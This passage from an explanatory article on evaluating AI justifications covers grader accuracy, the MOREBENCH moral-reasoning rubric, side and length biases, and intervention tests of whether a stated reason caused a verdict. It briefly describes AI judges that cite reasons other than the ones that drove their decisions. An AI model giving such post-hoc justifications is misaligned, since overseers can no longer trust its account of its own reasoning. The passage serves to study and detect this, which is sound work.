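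The automatic labels also seem to be too strict. In a human review of 360 responses, 92.7% of those labelled complete really were complete, but the labels recognised only 78.5% of the complete ones. If both rates applied to the correct decisions, the share with incomplete grounds would be about 29% instead of 40%. (The reviewers didn't draw a simple random sample, so this is only an estimate.)

The best of 17 general-purpose graders spotted the missing grounds with an AUC of only 0.577, where guessing would give 0.5. A grader that Zhao and colleagues trained on their own labels reached 0.692. Asking an ordinary LLM judge whether the reasoning looks sound is therefore a weak test.

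Moral dilemmas may have no correct verdict. *MOREBENCH* (2025) grades only the reasoning and advice, which addresses the complaint by Snoswell and colleagues that most moral benchmarks score verdicts. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend made out of kindness. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, based on how much it would help or harm a good answer. A language model judges which criteria the reasoning meets.

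A grader like this could favour one side of a dilemma. To check, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the average scores were almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. But the first group of experts had argued for a randomly assigned conclusion in each case, so even if the criteria strongly favoured one side in every case, the favoured arguments would be spread over both groups and the averages would still be similar. Comparing the two scores within each case would reveal such a bias.

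Length is another source of bias, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *MOREBENCH* therefore reports a second score, which is a model's average score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by its average answer length in characters. This may overcorrect, because doubling the length halves the score even if the extra text raises important considerations.

### Testing the stated reason

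A justification can be complete and correct without having caused the verdict. A judge may base its verdict on a story's date label but justify it by praising the dialogue, and a system may decide to reject a claim before working out the proper grounds. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the support that a response states from the factors that produced its decision, and their benchmark measures only the stated support. With closed models there is a further gap, because the reasoning that *MOREBENCH* grades is usually a summary of the original.

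Combining a graded justification with an intervention gives a better test. In the rejected claim, the evaluator can change the policy to cover the loss and leave the missed deadline and its waiver unchanged. The right decision is now to accept the claim, but a system that overlooked the waiver will still reject it. If the system that cited the lack of coverage also still rejects it, coverage probably didn't decide its verdict. If that system accepts, its verdict changes with the fact it cited, even if it wrote the justification afterwards.

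The cited fact has to be the only one that decides the case. Without the waiver, the claim would fail because of both the deadline and the coverage. Changing the coverage would then leave the rejection correct, and even a system that had relied on the lack of coverage would be right to keep its verdict.
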